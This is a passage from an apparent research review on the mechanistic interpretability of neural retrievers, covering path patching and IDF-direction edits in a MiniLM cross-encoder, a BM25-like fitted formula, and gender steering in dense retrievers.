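The results conflict most sharply on semantic matching. Wallat and colleagues found that deleting semantic similarity had no substantial effect on TCT-ColBERT, and they infer that the model seems to rely more on word matching. Park and colleagues found SAE features in SimLM that connect texts with different wording.

The feature labels are weak evidence of semantic matching, but the search results are much stronger evidence because they show that SimLM can find relevant passages that word matching misses. On the 988 development queries for which BM25 misses the marked passage entirely, SimLM has an MRR@10 of 0.185. This result doesn't depend on an SAE or on feature labels.

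SimLM's result doesn't rule out that TCT-ColBERT, a different retriever, depends more on shared words. But the removal experiment would probably have missed semantic matching even in SimLM, because a linear probe on the average of two vectors cannot detect whether the two texts match.

The choice of queries could also hide an effect. The 988 difficult queries make up 14 percent of the development set. If SimLM scored zero on them and the same as before on the rest, its overall MRR@10 would fall only from 0.411 to 0.385. Semantic matching presumably helps with other queries too, but a drop of this size would be hard to detect with 43 queries.

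Another possible explanation is incomplete removal, a weakness of erasing methods that *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (Canby et al., 2024) also reports. Incomplete removal would matter more if the deleted direction had represented the match between two texts.

The probe's design is therefore the best explanation for the null result, which should not count as evidence against semantic matching. A better experiment would derive the directions from the entry-by-entry product of query and passage vectors, delete them from TCT-ColBERT, and search with both ordinary queries and queries that BM25 fails on. If retrieval got worse only for the queries that BM25 fails on, the directions would be specific to matching without shared words.

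### Tracing a cross-encoder's score backwards

*Pathway to Relevance* combines four kinds of evidence about one model, the 12-layer cross-encoder ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2. It starts with path patching, which measures the effect of a sender, such as an attention head, on one chosen receiver. After storing the internal values for both texts, as in activation patching, the experimenter runs the baseline text twice more:

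1. Insert the sender's output from the perturbed text. Hold everything else at its baseline value, recompute only the receiver, and store the result.
2. Insert that receiver value, let the later components respond, and record the change in score.

Suppose head A raises the score by 1 directly and by another 2 through head B. Activation patching on A gives the total effect, 3. Path patching gives 1 when the receiver is the score and 2 when it is head B. The researchers first looked for heads that affect the score directly, then for heads that feed those, and so on back to the input.

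The experiment used 2,000 text pairs of two kinds. One kind appends a query word to the passage, and the other appends a related word that GPT-4o proposed, such as "Toronto" for the query word "Quebec". The heads' effects on the score were almost perfectly correlated between the two kinds (0.99), though the effects were larger for repeated query words. In this model, exact and semantic matching seem to use the same final heads, so treating them as separate abilities may be misleading.

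The trace produced three groups of heads:

- Thirteen matching heads in layers 0 to 8 attend from query words to identical or related words in the passage.
- Heads 8.10 and 9.11 spread information from the rarer query words to the rest of the query.
- Heads 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10 collect the result from the query words at the start marker, whose vector determines the score.

The attention patterns fit these roles. In the matching heads, attention had an average correlation of 0.50 with the similarity of the two words' input vectors, compared with 0.13 in other heads. In heads 8.10 and 9.11, attention to a query word correlated with its IDF at 0.78 and 0.83. The average correlation with IDF for the four final heads was 0.67. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports 0.88, 0.78 and 0.80 for the first three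 of these heads, but only 0.21 for head 10.10, which attends mainly to common words.

Replacing the matching heads' outputs with their averages lowered the mean score from 5.15 to −4.39 for passages with a repeated word and from −2.00 to −4.61 for passages with a related word, so the model depends on these heads. Ablating thirteen other heads would show how much of the drop is specific to this group.

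*Pathway to Relevance* gives contradictory evidence on whether these heads correct for passage length. Its main text reports that their attention falls as irrelevant sentences are added, but its appendix reports that attention rises even though the score falls. The evidence for diminishing returns is clearer. For most matching heads, attention rises sharply with a word's first occurrence and much less with later ones.

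### Editing word rarity and fitting a formula

To find where the model gets IDF, the researchers decomposed its table of input vectors, which has one row per token, into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Each pattern assigns one number to every token. The numbers in the strongest pattern had a correlation of −0.71 with IDF in MS MARCO, so they account for about half of the variance in IDF.

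They then changed a token's number and measured the effect on passage scores. The query was "computer science department number", and the two passages were "computer computer computer" and "science science science". Changing the number for "computer" toward higher IDF raised the first passage's score more than the second's, and the opposite change generally lowered it. Attention from the start marker to "computer" in head 10.1 changed accordingly.

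This intervention is better evidence than the correlation alone, but it isn't very specific. The edited token appears in the query and the first passage but not in the second passage, so almost any strong edit could change the first passage's score more. An edit of equal size along another pattern would be a useful control. The edits were also large, with factors of up to 40. A follow-up test used factors as extreme as −1,200 to reduce the weight of offensive words inserted into passages. The passage with the offensive word then ranked below the clean one in 80 percent of 17,537 cases.

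Finally, the researchers fitted a formula to the cross-encoder's scores. With *uᵢ* as the IDF-like number of query token *i*, with its sign reversed, and *mᵢ* as its weighted total attention to the passage in the matching heads, the formula has the form

$$\hat s=c+\sum_i\big(\alpha_i u_i+\beta_i m_i+\gamma_i u_i m_i\big)$$

The last term resembles BM25's product of IDF and term frequency, except that *mᵢ* also counts related words. On held-out MS MARCO pairs with short queries, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.82 with the cross-encoder's scores, compared with 0.42 for tuned BM25. The table shows results on 12 other datasets, where the models scored the ten passages BM25 ranked highest.

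| | Median correlation with the cross-encoder's scores | Mean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | – | 0.510 |
| Fitted formula | 0.840 | 0.451 |
| BM25 | 0.457 | 0.527 |
| Random inputs | 0.001 | 0.350 |

The formula follows the cross-encoder much more closely than BM25 does, even where BM25 ranks the passages better. That suits its purpose of describing the model. But the comparison favours the formula, because its inputs come from the cross-encoder's own attention and the researchers fitted new coefficients for each query length on these datasets, while BM25 has two adjustable constants.

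Random inputs are also a very weak control. Attention totals from thirteen other heads would be better, and refitting the formula without *uᵢmᵢ* would test whether the product matters. The path patching gives good evidence of how matching information reaches the score. The fit supports a rough resemblance to BM25, but it doesn't establish that the model multiplies the same quantities.

### Why this account does not transfer to a dual encoder

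The matching heads compare query words with passage words, and the final heads collect the results from the positions of the query words. A dual encoder processes the passage without the query, so it can't perform either step.

A dual encoder can still behave like BM25, because BM25 is itself a dot product. In the example from the beginning, the IDF values of "snowfall" and "average" are 6.91 and 2.20. A passage of average length with "snowfall" twice and "average" once has term-frequency factors of 1.375 and 1. The score is

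$$(6.91,\ 2.20)\cdot(1.375,\ 1)=9.50+2.20=11.70$$

The first vector depends only on the query and the collection, and the second only on the passage and the average length. A query encoder could therefore represent each word's rarity, a passage encoder could represent the word counts, and the final dot product would multiply them. Both encoders would need to represent the same word in a similar direction, but no attention head would have to match a query word with a passage word. Finding BM25-like scores in a dual encoder would not imply that it contains the cross-encoder's circuit.

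The IDF pattern is the finding most likely to hold for dense retrievers, since probes also detect IDF in BERT's input vectors. A separate test would be needed to show whether a dense retriever uses it, such as editing the pattern only in the query encoder's input and measuring how the ranking changes.

### Several methods on one dense retriever

Some studies apply more than one method to the same dense retriever. Wallat and colleagues combined probing with removal, Cai and colleagues combined sparse features with erasure, and Fayyaz and colleagues used attribution to choose their behavioural tests. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff come closest to combining head-level patching with edits along a direction. They used activation patching, path patching, ablation, attention patterns and steering in their study of gender.

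The results show why attention patterns need a causal check. The late heads that path patching identified attended strongly to the separator token at the end of the passage, but activation patching at that position had no effect on the score gaps between male, female and neutral versions. The separator may affect the score in other ways, but it did not contribute to these gaps.

For steering, they averaged the difference in activations between paired female and male versions, then added multiples of it, from −5 to 5, while the model ran on 100 passages. In a DistilBERT retriever that averages its token vectors, adding this direction at the late heads favoured the female versions at one extreme and the male versions at the other. Adding it to the input vectors shrank the gap between versions with both positive and negative multiples. They could not tell whether this edit had a real neutralizing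 effect or acted as noise.

Steering the late heads supports the path patching results, because editing them shifts the scores in a predictable direction. But the same heads also respond to query words, so a direction computed from gendered pairs may change word matching too. One could test this by applying the edit to passages with no gendered words and checking whether their ranking changes.
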